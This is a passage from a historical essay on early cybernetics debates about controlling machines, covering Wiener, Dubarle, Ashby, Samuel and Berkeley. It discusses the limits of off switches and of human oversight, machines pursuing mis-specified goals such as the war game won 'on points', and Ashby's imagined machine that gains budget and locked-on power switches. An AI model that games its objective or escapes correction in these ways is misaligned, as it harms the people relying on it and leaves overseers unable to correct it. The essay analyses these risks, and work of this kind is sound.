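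Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Ann and Bob agree to take $150 each. Carl, who would get nothing, offers Bob $200 and keeps $100. Ann then offers Carl $150. This can go on forever, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the others a better deal. Wiener saw the same coalitions and betrayals in business, diplomacy and war.

Wiener then argued that von Neumann's player, "a completely intelligent, completely ruthless person", was a perversion of the facts. Real games, he said, also include fools, whose behaviour is about as predictable as a rat's in a maze. Advertisers and politicians use opinion surveys to find out what will make these fools buy a cigarette or vote for a candidate. Wiener added that, fortunately, nobody is entirely a fool or a knave.

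The criticism is only partly fair to the mathematics. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that when two players have opposed interests, each has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, clever or stupid. Suppose two people each show a coin, and you win $1 if the coins match and lose $1 if they don't. If you show heads at random half the time, you will break even on average, whatever your opponent does. If he shows heads 70 per cent of the time, you can win an average of 40 cents a game by always showing heads. Fools are therefore more profitable opponents, as Wiener wrote, but this follows from the theory, so it is not an objection to it.

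"Ruthless" is also too strong. The theory takes the players' preferences as given, and a player may prefer her neighbours to be well fed. There is no room for kindness when one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not every game is like that.

Wiener was right that game theory did not give a single result for games with many players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described sets of possible results and left the choice among them to social custom. However, large markets can be more orderly than Wiener thought. In 1963 the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved, under fairly strong assumptions, that as the number of traders grows, the results that no coalition can improve on narrow to those produced by competitive prices.

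Repeated dealings can also keep people honest. Suppose honest traders earn $3 a round, while a cheat earns $5 once and then only $1 a round because nobody trusts him. Honesty pays better if the chance of another round is always above one half. People behaved well in Wiener's village for much the same reason, so game theory can describe both the stability he admired and the betrayals he feared.

Wiener's better complaint was about where people applied the theory. He agreed that a lawsuit is a game in von Neumann's sense, because each lawyer deliberately tries to confuse the other side. A physicist has no such opponent and wastes his time if he guards against deception by nature. Governments deal with cases in between. A government that always assumes a perfectly hostile opponent will be safe from deception, but it may also turn down an honest offer. Wiener believed that American agencies were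 already using the theory for military purposes. He also believed that the Russians had improved it by allowing for the players' tiredness, but he cited no documents for this.

### Dubarle's machine for governing

On 28 December 1948, about two months after *Cybernetics* appeared, *Le Monde* published a review by Dominique Dubarle. Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. In *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Triclot counts the review among the earliest articles in the general press about the new computers. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints it.

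Dubarle thought the computers were probably more important than the atomic bomb. They could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less than the shell's time in the air, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He grouped them with gun predictors, chess machines and machines that might run a postal bank, because they all collected information and used it to reach a result or decision.

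The next step might be a machine for governing. It would collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population, and calculate the probable effects of each possible policy. Gun predictors already dealt with probabilities, and chess machines could choose favourable moves. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every field. The state would not need violence, because it could offer everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. A manufacturer who ignored the plan might find that his suppliers and customers had already made other arrangements.

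Dubarle doubted this would happen soon. The machine would need an enormous amount of data, and human affairs are like a game whose rules change during play, partly because the players react to what has happened. His example was the American election of the previous month, when the Gallup poll wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose.

A forecast can itself cause such a reaction and still be useful. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses half a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50, because her supporters stay at home. If the pollster publishes 55, she gets only 52.5, but if he publishes 53.3, she gets about 53.3 and his forecast is right. The economist Herbert Simon made this argument in 1954. Adjusting forecasts in this way helps a governing machine only if the machine can predict how people will react,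 and they may react differently once they realise what it is doing.

Dubarle saw only two ways to make people predictable enough. Shrewd players could exploit most people's ignorance of what was happening, perhaps after deliberately dulling their awareness. Or people could willingly leave the decisions to a few arbitrarily privileged leaders. He feared a world state that used conscious injustice to produce the "statistical happiness of the masses", in Wiener's translation, and thought it would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

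Triclot connects this vision with French computing. Louis Couffignal, who led the country's main computer project, modeled his machine on an office full of clerks, so it was natural in France to think of a computer as an administrator. By September 1950 Dubarle had become much calmer. He wrote in the magazine *Esprit* that the means for scientific government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about it.

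### Wiener's answer to Dubarle

Wiener translated a long passage of Dubarle's review for *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He described the state as the "best-informed" player, where Dubarle had called it the shrewdest. The change suited Wiener's interest in information.

Wiener feared that some people would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not expect such a machine to take control of humanity by itself, because he thought it far too crude, without a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Political leaders might also do without the machine and govern by techniques that were just as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities. In his view both sides in the Cold War were already doing this through groups of officials who worked mechanically, though neither side had a single machine that made policy. He thought an army, a bureau or a corporation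 was also a machine if it used people as cogs.

This warning is about using machines to control people, and the danger would remain even if operators could control the machine. A governing machine that its operators understood perfectly and could stop at any moment might be an excellent tool for a dictator.

However, Wiener called offices and armies machines, which made it harder to see what a computer adds. Suppose a government wants to check the files of ten million citizens once a year. If each clerk checks 50 files a day for 250 days, it needs 800 clerks, any of whom might refuse, make mistakes or talk to a journalist. A computer that checks 50 files a second finishes in less than three days, so the government can pursue the same aims without the consent of 800 people.

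Wiener thought people were safe for the time being because the machine could not account for the great variety of human behaviour. It could dominate only a society whose members had become nearly alike. But this protection depends partly on the state of technology, and a government can weaken it by making people more predictable, as Dubarle had suggested.

*Le Monde* returned to the subject in October 1980, in an article by Lucien Kalfon that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. Kalfon wrote that France by then had 120,000 automated filing systems and that the average French person appeared in about two hundred files. He concluded, much as Wiener had, that governing machines made the people who held them more effective but no wiser.

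### Ashby's unintelligible instructions

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested his own governing machine in the same month as Dubarle. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, credits him with extending the idea of a machine to learning and adaptation. Ashby had just built the homeostat, a device of four linked electrical units. Whenever the reading on one unit went outside its limits, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, repeating this until the whole device settled. It could do this without anyone knowing in advance which connections would work, or understanding afterwards why they did.

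In *Design for a Brain*, an article in *Electronic Engineering*, Ashby imagined a far more powerful machine of this type. People might feed it tables of statistics and volumes of scientific facts, and it might eventually produce long and intricate instructions for solving political and economic problems. The people who had to obey the instructions would find them rather meaningless, but the problems would gradually disappear.

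Ashby warned that the machine would rate actions by their effect on itself rather than their benefit to people. A society that depended on it for planning might let it take more and more of the national budget, and even agree to lock its power switches in the "on" position. He suggested that the simplest way to find out how this would end was to build the machine.

People can reasonably obey instructions they do not understand if they can check the results. Patients take drugs without knowing the chemistry, but they or their doctors can see whether the fever falls, and can stop the treatment if it doesn't. A country has more trouble doing this. If the machine orders the government to close a thousand schools, the results may take ten years to appear, and nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Meanwhile, a teacher who knows that a figure is wrong cannot warn anyone that the order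 is mistaken, because she does not know that the order relies on that figure. By Wiener's standards this is a bad system even if the machine is benevolent, because the people who carry out its orders cannot send back useful corrections.

Ashby's followers also meet both of Dubarle's conditions for a predictable population, because they do not understand what is happening and they leave the decisions to something else.

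### The FBI and Wiener

Wiener complained that the men who ran American science thought like detectives, and that this was one of the main reasons so much scientific work was barren. He also had reason to worry about the police, because in 1951 Massachusetts indicted his MIT colleague Dirk Struik, a Marxist mathematician, for conspiring to overthrow the government. The case never came to trial, but Struik could not teach for five years.

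The evidence about the FBI's interest in Wiener himself is thinner. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman reported in 2005 that the Bureau had kept a file on him. In April 2018 the journalist JPat Brown requested the Bureau's "preprocessed" files on Wiener, meaning those already prepared for release. The request, *Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)* (Brown, 2018), is labelled "No Responsive Documents". This does not contradict the biographers, because the FBI may never have prepared the file for release, or may have destroyed it or moved it to another archive.

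The Bureau's file on Wiener shows that it was interested in him, but not that it watched him closely, because a file can contain anything from newspaper cuttings to informers' reports.

### When knowledge is dangerous

When Wiener refused to send his paper to a missile engineer in 1947, he seemed to accept that some knowledge may be too dangerous for a society to let circulate freely.

Wiener could argue that he refused in public and published his reasons, so anyone could tell him he was wrong. People cannot argue with a secret programme if they do not know it exists. But for the engineer the effect was the same as censorship, and Wiener had appointed himself the censor. His own theory gives people as much reason to distrust scientists as generals when nobody can correct them.

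The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that secrecy among scientists can matter. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their results on chain reactions. A group in Paris published anyway, but in 1940 the Americans held back their finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Still, the episode is a better argument for withholding a paper than any Wiener gave.

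Wiener thought that the only secret about the bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. He guessed that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. The United States gave this secret away at Hiroshima. Its secrecy had already provided a clue in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin.

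If Wiener was right that the most useful secret about a weapon is that it can be built, then keeping that secret also does the most harm to public control, because citizens cannot object to a weapon they do not know is possible. A government could reasonably compromise by hiding how a weapon works but telling the public what it does, what it costs and who decides to use it. Wiener did not propose this, but it would protect some dangerous knowledge and still let people correct their rulers.

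The compromise is hard to apply. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a general account of the danger until February 1955. People who might live downwind of a bomb needed to know about fallout, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from the fallout's composition that much of the test bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, which was part of the secret of its design.

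## Wiener and Samuel on whether people can control learning machines

In 1950 Wiener thought a governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. By the end of the decade he was less confident, partly because of a checkers program that had learned to beat the IBM engineer who wrote it, Arthur Samuel. Samuel saw no threat in this, and the two men disagreed about it in the journal *Science* in 1960.

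### How the checkers program learned

No computer could play checkers by working through every possible game. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of possible choices at 1 followed by 40 zeros. A machine that examined a billion of them a second would need more than 20 trillion times the present age of the universe. Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was.

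To make the estimate, the program scored several features of the position, multiplied each score by a weight, and added the results. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in August 1963, Wiener illustrated this with command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. The weights might be 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move leads to a position that rates 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while another leads to a position that rates 2 on all three. With the first weights, the moves score 33 and 30, so the program plays the first move. With the second weights, they score 31 and 34, so it plays the other one.

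In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described giving the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that might be relevant to the game. He knew that the list was incomplete, and he did not know how much weight each feature should have, or even whether it helped or hurt the player.

The program found the weights by checking its own estimates. Suppose it scores a position at +5, then looks several moves ahead and finds that the best play leads to a position worth −3. The first score was too high, so the program lowers the weights of the features that had raised it. Samuel had the learning version play against a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, its new weights replaced the copy's.

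Samuel fixed the weight the program gave to having more pieces than its opponent, which gave its learning a direction. Without some constraint like this, the program could have made all its estimates agree by giving every position the same score, which would have been useless for choosing a move.

After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, Samuel's program could play better than he could. This was a modest standard, because Samuel was no expert. Wiener reported that Samuel could beat it again after some instruction and practice, but according to Burck, it consistently beat him by October 1964. Wiener expected the program to approach master level soon, but the best human players still defeated it easily in 1966.

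Wiener simplified the method a little. He described a machine that stopped from time to time to review old games and choose the weights associated with winning. But in both versions the weights came from the machine's experience, not from the programmer, so the program was a real, if small, example of a learning machine.

### Wiener's warning in *Science*

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is adapted from a lecture Wiener gave to scientists in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He began with the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Many people concluded that a machine must always be open to human interference, and they laughed at the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might come to rule mankind.

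Wiener rejected the belief completely. He pointed out that checkers programs used tactics their programmers had not foreseen, and that even the weights behind their strategy were original. A trick that had always worked for a human opponent might suddenly fail. As a machine learned, its designer and operators could no longer follow many of the steps by which it reached its conclusions, or see the purpose of many of its moves.

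Wiener conceded that people can, in principle, sooner or later understand the behaviour of anything they build, but he worried about how long this takes. If a machine makes one decision a second and an analyst needs a day to understand each, an hour's decisions will keep the analyst busy for almost ten years. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees the danger and reacts correctly, but only after the car has hit the wall.

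Wiener also saw no definite limit to how far learning could go. The simplest machines followed a fixed policy, newer ones improved their policy, and others might improve the way they improved it. He expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

Wiener repeated his complaint about von Neumann's perfectly rational player. Admiral Nelson, he said, attacked boldly because he knew that the continental fleets had little experience at sea. If Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long and perhaps losing war. Learning machines play more like Nelson, since they rely on the record of actual games. This makes them more dangerous opponents than a theory of perfect play would suggest, but also dependent on a good record.

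### Why a switch is not enough

Wiener disagreed with the usual reassurance that somebody can always turn the machine off. He argued that human action depends on feedback, so a person needs to know when to act as well as have the means. He compared an operator with a working switch but no useful information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his legs are or whether he is about to fall.

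The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had this problem in 1979. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and they could have stopped it by closing a second valve. They took more than two hours to do so, because a light on the control panel led them to think the first valve had shut. In the meantime they cut back the emergency water cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted.

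Wiener's own example was a bottle factory whose machines had instructions to produce as much as possible. The owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of bottles nobody wanted before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but the loss follows a simple rule:

loss = rate of surplus output × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory makes 100,000 unwanted bottles a day at 3 cents each, wasting $3,000 a day. The managers take 60 days to notice the full warehouses, another 90 to realise that customers have gone for good, and 30 more to shut the plant down. Over those 180 days they lose $540,000. An instant off switch would save only the last 30 days, so they would still lose $450,000. If a new machine works ten times as fast and the managers are no quicker, they lose $5.4 million. To keep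 the loss at $540,000, they would have to notice, understand and act within 18 days.

Something similar happened much faster on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its engineers tried to fix the fault in that time but misunderstood it, and they made the problem worse by removing new software from the computers that were working properly. The program was not a learning machine, so Wiener's point about delay applies to ordinary automation too.

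An engineer can add a rule to the bottle factory that halts production when the warehouse holds a million bottles, which limits the loss to ten days' output, or $30,000. A machine can enforce this rule as fast as another machine makes bottles, so the managers' slowness no longer matters. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, which leads to the other part of Wiener's argument, about what people tell machines to do.

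### A victory on points

The machines in the bottle factory work perfectly, but their goal is to make "as many bottles as possible", while the owner wants to make money. Their speed would have done no harm if he had given them the right goal, and if they had been slow, he would have discovered the mistake before it did much harm. Wiener feared the combination of a wrong goal and a fast machine. He wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine whose action is fast and irrevocable, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

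The idea was older than Samuel's program. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener wrote in an unpublished 1949 newspaper essay that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else. Learning made the danger more serious because a machine that discovers its own strategies has more ways to satisfy a badly chosen goal.

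Wiener's most frightening case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. A checkers program can lose thousands of games and improve, but a war machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be dead before the machine had enough experience. Its designers would have to train it on war games, as armies already trained their officers. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning such a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice even national survival.

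For example, suppose the game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed. A plan that destroys 90 bases and loses 40 of the country's own cities scores 90, while staying at peace scores nothing. If the designers deduct one point for each city lost, the plan still beats peace by 50 points. The machine would choose peace only if they deducted more than 2.25 points per city. Wiener later said that the designers must explicitly include survival in the definition of victory, but they must also give it enough weight.

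A mild version of this happened in a real war game. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national tournament of a science-fiction game with a fleet he had designed using a learning program called Eurisko. The organisers changed the rules, but he won again the next year, partly by having the fleet destroy its own damaged spaceships so that they did not slow down the others, a tactic that would have required a real admiral to consider the crews.

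Wiener also made a weaker argument, comparing intelligent machines with slaves. He wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He thought that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have dominated a less intelligent master, and that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved. But the Greek slave had his own wishes, and Wiener had not shown that a machine would have any. The comparison works better if the master merely gets into the habit of following advice he cannot judge.

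### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published his reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and called it a refutation. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that "it does not possess a will", and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Freethink's version of this sentence includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those its programmer specified, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or think that humans are just as mechanical and have no real will.

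This is a good reply to the comparison with slaves. Samuel's program did not want to win at checkers or resent losing, and nothing in its design would have led it to resist its operator. The reply is also a fair warning against reading Wiener's genies and sorcerers too literally. But Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people would not have troubled everyone in his field. According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs that solved problems by rules of thumb, argued that a person was no more or less determinate than a computer.

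Wiener and Samuel disagreed about originality mostly because they used the same words differently. The answer to 48,271 × 90,613 follows from what an engineer puts into a calculator, although the engineer has probably never thought of it. Samuel's program likewise contained only his instructions and what followed from them in play, but he did not know what would follow, and he had said that the correct weights were unknown when he started. Samuel was therefore right that the program's behaviour came from his instructions, and Wiener was right that the programmer could not foresee it.

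Wiener later offered Samuel's defeats by his own program as evidence, arguing that if Samuel had foreseen everything it would do, he should have had no difficulty beating it. This doesn't quite follow, because a person can know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose if he cannot do the calculations himself. Samuel himself attributed his losses to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, and insisted that it contained no knowledge a person could not have. But the explanation hardly matters for Wiener's purposes, because a programmer who cannot finish the calculation in time cannot predict the move either.

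Samuel's argument about will does not answer Wiener's points about speed and badly chosen goals. The bottle factory can ruin its owner, and the war machine can destroy its own country, without having a will or malfunctioning. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes this danger quite well. A programmer specifies victory, the sacrifice of 40 cities follows from it by the programmer's own rules, and the human origin of the intention does not lessen the harm.

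Newspapers reduced the disagreement to whether machines would take over. Freethink reproduces one headline about Wiener's lecture, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another announcing that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains. IBM sold computers and so had an interest in calming its customers, which is a reason to examine Samuel's argument carefully. But he understood the program better than anyone else, and he held the same view for another twenty years.

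### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener developed the argument about goals in lectures at Yale in January 1962, at a seminar near Paris that summer, and then in his 1964 book, *God & Golem, Inc.* The golem in legend was a clay figure that a rabbi in Prague brought to life. Wiener wrote about religion and magic because he thought old stories contained good advice about powerful tools.

His favourite was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". An old couple receive a charm that grants three wishes, and they ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is giving them £200. Wiener took the lesson to be that magic grants wishes literally, without regard for conditions that seemed too obvious to mention. He expected learning machines to behave in the same way.

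Wiener explained that people normally avoid such disasters without stating every condition because they pursue a goal in stages. They compare each result with what they expected and turn back if something looks wrong. In his terms, the feedback goes through them. If designers put all the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they must foresee every step. Wiener said that he would very much hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

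He was also sceptical of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump that breaks down, for instance, should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener thought the technique useful against dangers that engineers already understand, but of very little value against those they have not recognised. This is his answer to the stock limit in the bottle factory. The limit would protect the owner from overproduction, but not from a machine that met its target by making bottles too thin to hold anything.

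The reply is sound but incomplete. Engineers cannot write a rule against an unknown danger, but they can set general limits. A new machine can work slowly, in one factory, with a small budget, and the owner can extend its use as he learns more. Such limits reduce the damage from mistakes nobody has thought of. Slow operation also matters because a manual control, like the handle in Wiener's car, helps only if people have time to use it. These limits cost money, however, and a firm or an army that fears a faster rival may decide not to pay for them.

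Wiener's remedy was to divide the work between people and machines. He did not believe linguists could write a complete set of rules for good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator correct the translating machine and teach it by exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine might offer several versions of each sentence for the expert to choose from. Similarly, doctors could use a computer to pick out facts for a diagnosis, without letting it complete the diagnosis alone. He warned that a medical machine with a fixed policy and no doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

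This arrangement depends on the expert continuing to pay attention. Suppose a diagnostic machine makes 5 mistakes in every 100 cases and a careful doctor catches four of them. After months of mostly correct suggestions, she reads only one case in five carefully and accepts the rest. She now misses more than four of the five mistakes on average, so the patients are hardly safer than if the machine had worked alone, even though the system still formally has a human critic.

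Wiener knew that people might prefer to give up this responsibility. He described a type of engineer or manager, the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines because they are fast and obedient. Such a person could also blame the machine for a terrible decision. Wiener compared this with firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier has to believe he fired a fatal shot. He expected the official who started the last atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

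### Intellectual laziness

*Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before Wiener's death, contains his shortest statement of the problem. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said that the danger existed and was "essentially intellectual laziness". He thought people admired gadgets so much that they might let a machine decide how it should be used. If people were less clever than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not murder.

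Wiener made more cautious claims about what machines could do than he had in 1960. He said that computers were not learning more than people and would not for a long time, if ever. He also said that a takeover by thinking robots was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He guessed that only one computer in ten was being put to intelligent use, because many owners were trying to buy intelligence they did not have. When the interviewer asked whether some automation was unintelligent, he said it definitely was but declined to give examples because that was not his field. His claim about laziness was an observation about attitudes, and he had little evidence about how factories and offices worked.

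He was more specific about nuclear war, calling it "top-level foolishness" to train machines on artificial measures of success when nobody had any experience of such a war. He thought armies needed a machine that showed them what would happen in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to press the button, rather than one that showed them when to press it. This suggestion was unusually practical because it used the computer's speed to explore consequences and left the decision to people. However, the forecasts would still depend on somebody's assumptions about a war that had never happened.

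The interviewer also asked whether it was too late to halt automation. Wiener said that knowledge of computers was irreversible, like the knowledge Adam and Eve gained from the forbidden fruit. Von Neumann had thought much the same about technology in general, but Wiener drew a different conclusion because he separated having a machine from using it. He said that societies had restrained advances before and that nobody had to use a new weapon immediately. He gave the example of an automatic factory that could make more than the whole market could buy, and said that automation no longer fitted in with laissez-faire.

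In the article printed with the interview, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, compared the growth of computing to a river. Nobody could stop it from reaching the sea, he said, but people could build dams to control the flow. He and Wiener both wanted restraint without a ban, but neither explained who should impose it. Wiener's complaint about laziness does not help much with that question, because a careful operator can be as helpless as a lazy one if the machine is too fast or the owner has chosen the wrong goal.

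### Samuel's later view

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1964 he told *Fortune* that programs would one day modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But he said people would first have to show them how, which would require greater understanding. He therefore thought people would necessarily stay in charge.

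Samuel's own checkers program complicates this claim. He understood how it learned but didn't understand checkers well enough to choose the weights himself, and the program still became a better player than he was. He could at least read the weights afterwards, because the program used only 16 features at a time. People might understand how a much larger machine learns but have very little idea of what it has learned.

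Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. He thought such a machine as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, mainly because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Burck added an estimate by others that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. This argument is much weaker than Samuel's, because the arithmetic is badly wrong. Burck's own figures were 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, which comes to roughly $10.5 billion, less than half the cost of sending astronauts to the Moon. The higher figure is correct only if every cell connects to every other cell.

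In 1981 P. R. Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on a paper about automatic machinery that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In a draft dated 3 March, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the *Science* article. Samuel wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. The next day Samuel (1981) sent Masani revised comments with a letter, admitting that it was very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

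Samuel had good reasons for part of this judgment. Computers had been extremely useful, and the automatic factory was taking far longer than Wiener had expected, because even simple factory jobs depend on vision. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been too pessimistic about computers' ability to store and process information. He was generous about Wiener's assessment of the social effects of automatic factories, writing that it was still valid.

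But by 1981 few learning machines controlled anything fast or dangerous, so the lack of a disaster is little evidence for or against Wiener's warning. One incident closely resembled his war game. On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed warnings of a huge Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. They had a separate source of information and a few minutes to use it, both of which Wiener had said people would need.

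In his drafts Samuel quoted with approval a line from Wiener's earlier paper attributing the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He thought Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings. But Wiener had also blamed human failings in 1964, when he talked about laziness and suicide, so the two men agreed about who would be at fault. Samuel found this reassuring, whereas Wiener thought people had survived their stupidity so far partly because their tools were too weak for it to destroy them.

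## Berkeley, Turing and Good on controlling machines that think

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people could control a learning machine, but neither proposed a public body to do it. Edmund Berkeley (1909–1988) had proposed one in 1949. He was an actuary at the Prudential insurance company and had worked on computers at Harvard as a naval officer during the war. According to *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, his entry in the archival directory SNAC, a "hazards project" at Prudential convinced him that nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humankind. When the company abandoned the project, he left to work for himself as a writer, publisher and builder of small robots.

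*Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) explained to general readers how the existing computers worked. History of Information's *Edmund Berkeley Publishes "Giant Brains," the First Popular Book on Electronic Computers* notes that it had the same publisher as Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The last chapter is about how society might control the machines. Montfort (2007), in *You Can and Must Understand Giant Brains Now!*, admired much of the book but found this chapter "overly wide-ranging". It does wander, from *Frankenstein* to the treatment of prejudice, but it also names the bodies that should control the machines, which von Neumann and Wiener seldom did.

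### Machines that think and act

Berkeley began with the argument that a machine that only thinks needs no control, because it just turns some information into other information, and information is just an arrangement of marks. He rejected this because people build such machines to use the answers. A guided missile, for example, has a mechanical brain only to reach its target. He therefore discussed the combination of a machine that thinks and a machine that acts, which he called a robot machine. This definition leaves out important cases in which a person acts on the machine's answers. If a bank clerk refuses every loan that a computer marks as risky, the applicants are no better off than if a machine had refused them.

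Berkeley doubted that robot machines would endanger people of their own free will. He thought the danger would come from "antisocial human beings" who got access to the controls. Computers had already helped with calculations for atomic explosives and guided missiles, and he thought existing weapons could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two. This was an exaggeration in 1949, when the United States had fewer than 300 atomic bombs. He saw no escape, because nobody could go back to a simpler past or stop the growth of technical knowledge, and a plane flying at 300 miles an hour could reach any place on earth within 48 hours.

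The other danger was unemployment. A few factories might, like hydroelectric plants, need only a watchman, and many more would lose a large part of their workforce. Workers would ask what to do when a machine made years of skill worthless, and businessmen how to sell their goods if half of their customers lost their jobs. Wiener also thought this loss of customers might ruin the industries that adopted automation.

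Berkeley was more hopeful than Wiener because he saw unemployment as a problem of sharing abundance. He pointed out that American employment rose from 45 million in 1939 to 52.5 million in 1943, while the index of industrial production rose from 109 to 239. Employment therefore grew by 17 per cent and output by 119 per cent, so output per worker nearly doubled. Production can clearly grow very fast, although this comparison overstates the gain per worker, because people worked longer hours during the war and many moved into factories from other jobs.

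Berkeley wanted a rule for dividing the net profits of robot machinery between the people who devised it and the rest of society. The money would reward inventors, support people who lost their jobs, reduce prices and pay for research. Berkeley went further than Wiener, but he did not say what share each side should get. He also did not explain how to work out how much of a company's profit came from its robots rather than from other advantages, such as a good location.

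### Inspecting factories and calculations

Berkeley first described the controls people could adopt if they were reasonable. For many kinds of robot machine he favoured private ownership with public regulation, as with American railways, banks and airlines. He thought others needed stricter control. Congress had put atomic energy under a public commission in 1946, and Berkeley thought the Department of Defense should closely control all American work on guided missiles and automatic gunfire. This is unlikely to have reassured Wiener, since the department was the main customer for both.

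Berkeley wanted an international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, to inspect and control robot machines that affected public safety anywhere in the world. It would answer to a legislature or executive representing everyone on earth. Making missiles and robot pilots takes great skill, so the agency would know which factories to visit. It would also inspect the problems that people were solving on giant brains, because these machines could help scientists design weapons of mass destruction.

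These proposals involve inspecting machines and their work. Berkeley did not suggest watching the population. A calculation is much harder to inspect than a factory. An inspector can count missiles, but a stack of punched cards may describe a shock wave from an atomic bomb, a mining charge or a supersonic aircraft. To tell which, he has to understand the numbers, or ask the scientists what the numbers are for and decide whether to believe the answer. Barnard and colleagues met the same difficulty with atomic plants in 1946.

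The number of computers matters too. Suppose each machine runs 20 problems a week and an inspector can properly examine ten. Ten computers would need 20 inspectors, which was feasible in 1949, when there were very few large computers. Ten thousand computers would need 20,000 inspectors, who would be reading so much of the world's unpublished research that inspecting the machines would amount to surveillance of their users.

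### The treatment of prejudice

Berkeley admitted that his scheme was "glaringly impractical", because people are unreasonable most of the time. He considered ignorance a small obstacle and expected it to decline as the public learned about science. He worked hard to teach the public himself, and *Giant Brains* includes the design of a tiny computer called Simon, which could handle only the numbers 0 to 3. Montfort reports that a mechanic and two engineering students built one in 1950 for about $600.

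Prejudice was a much bigger obstacle, since information does not change attitudes people hold before they look at any evidence. Berkeley called it an infectious disease. Someone who lacks affection, food or opportunity becomes resentful, and vents that resentment by hurting other people or believing myths. The cure was to win his trust and let him talk until he saw through his own beliefs. The remaining obstacle was a narrow point of view. A two-year-old grabs any toy he sees. Most adults have wider loyalties, but these tend to stop at the family or the nation. Berkeley thought controlling robot machines would require loyalty to human society as a whole.

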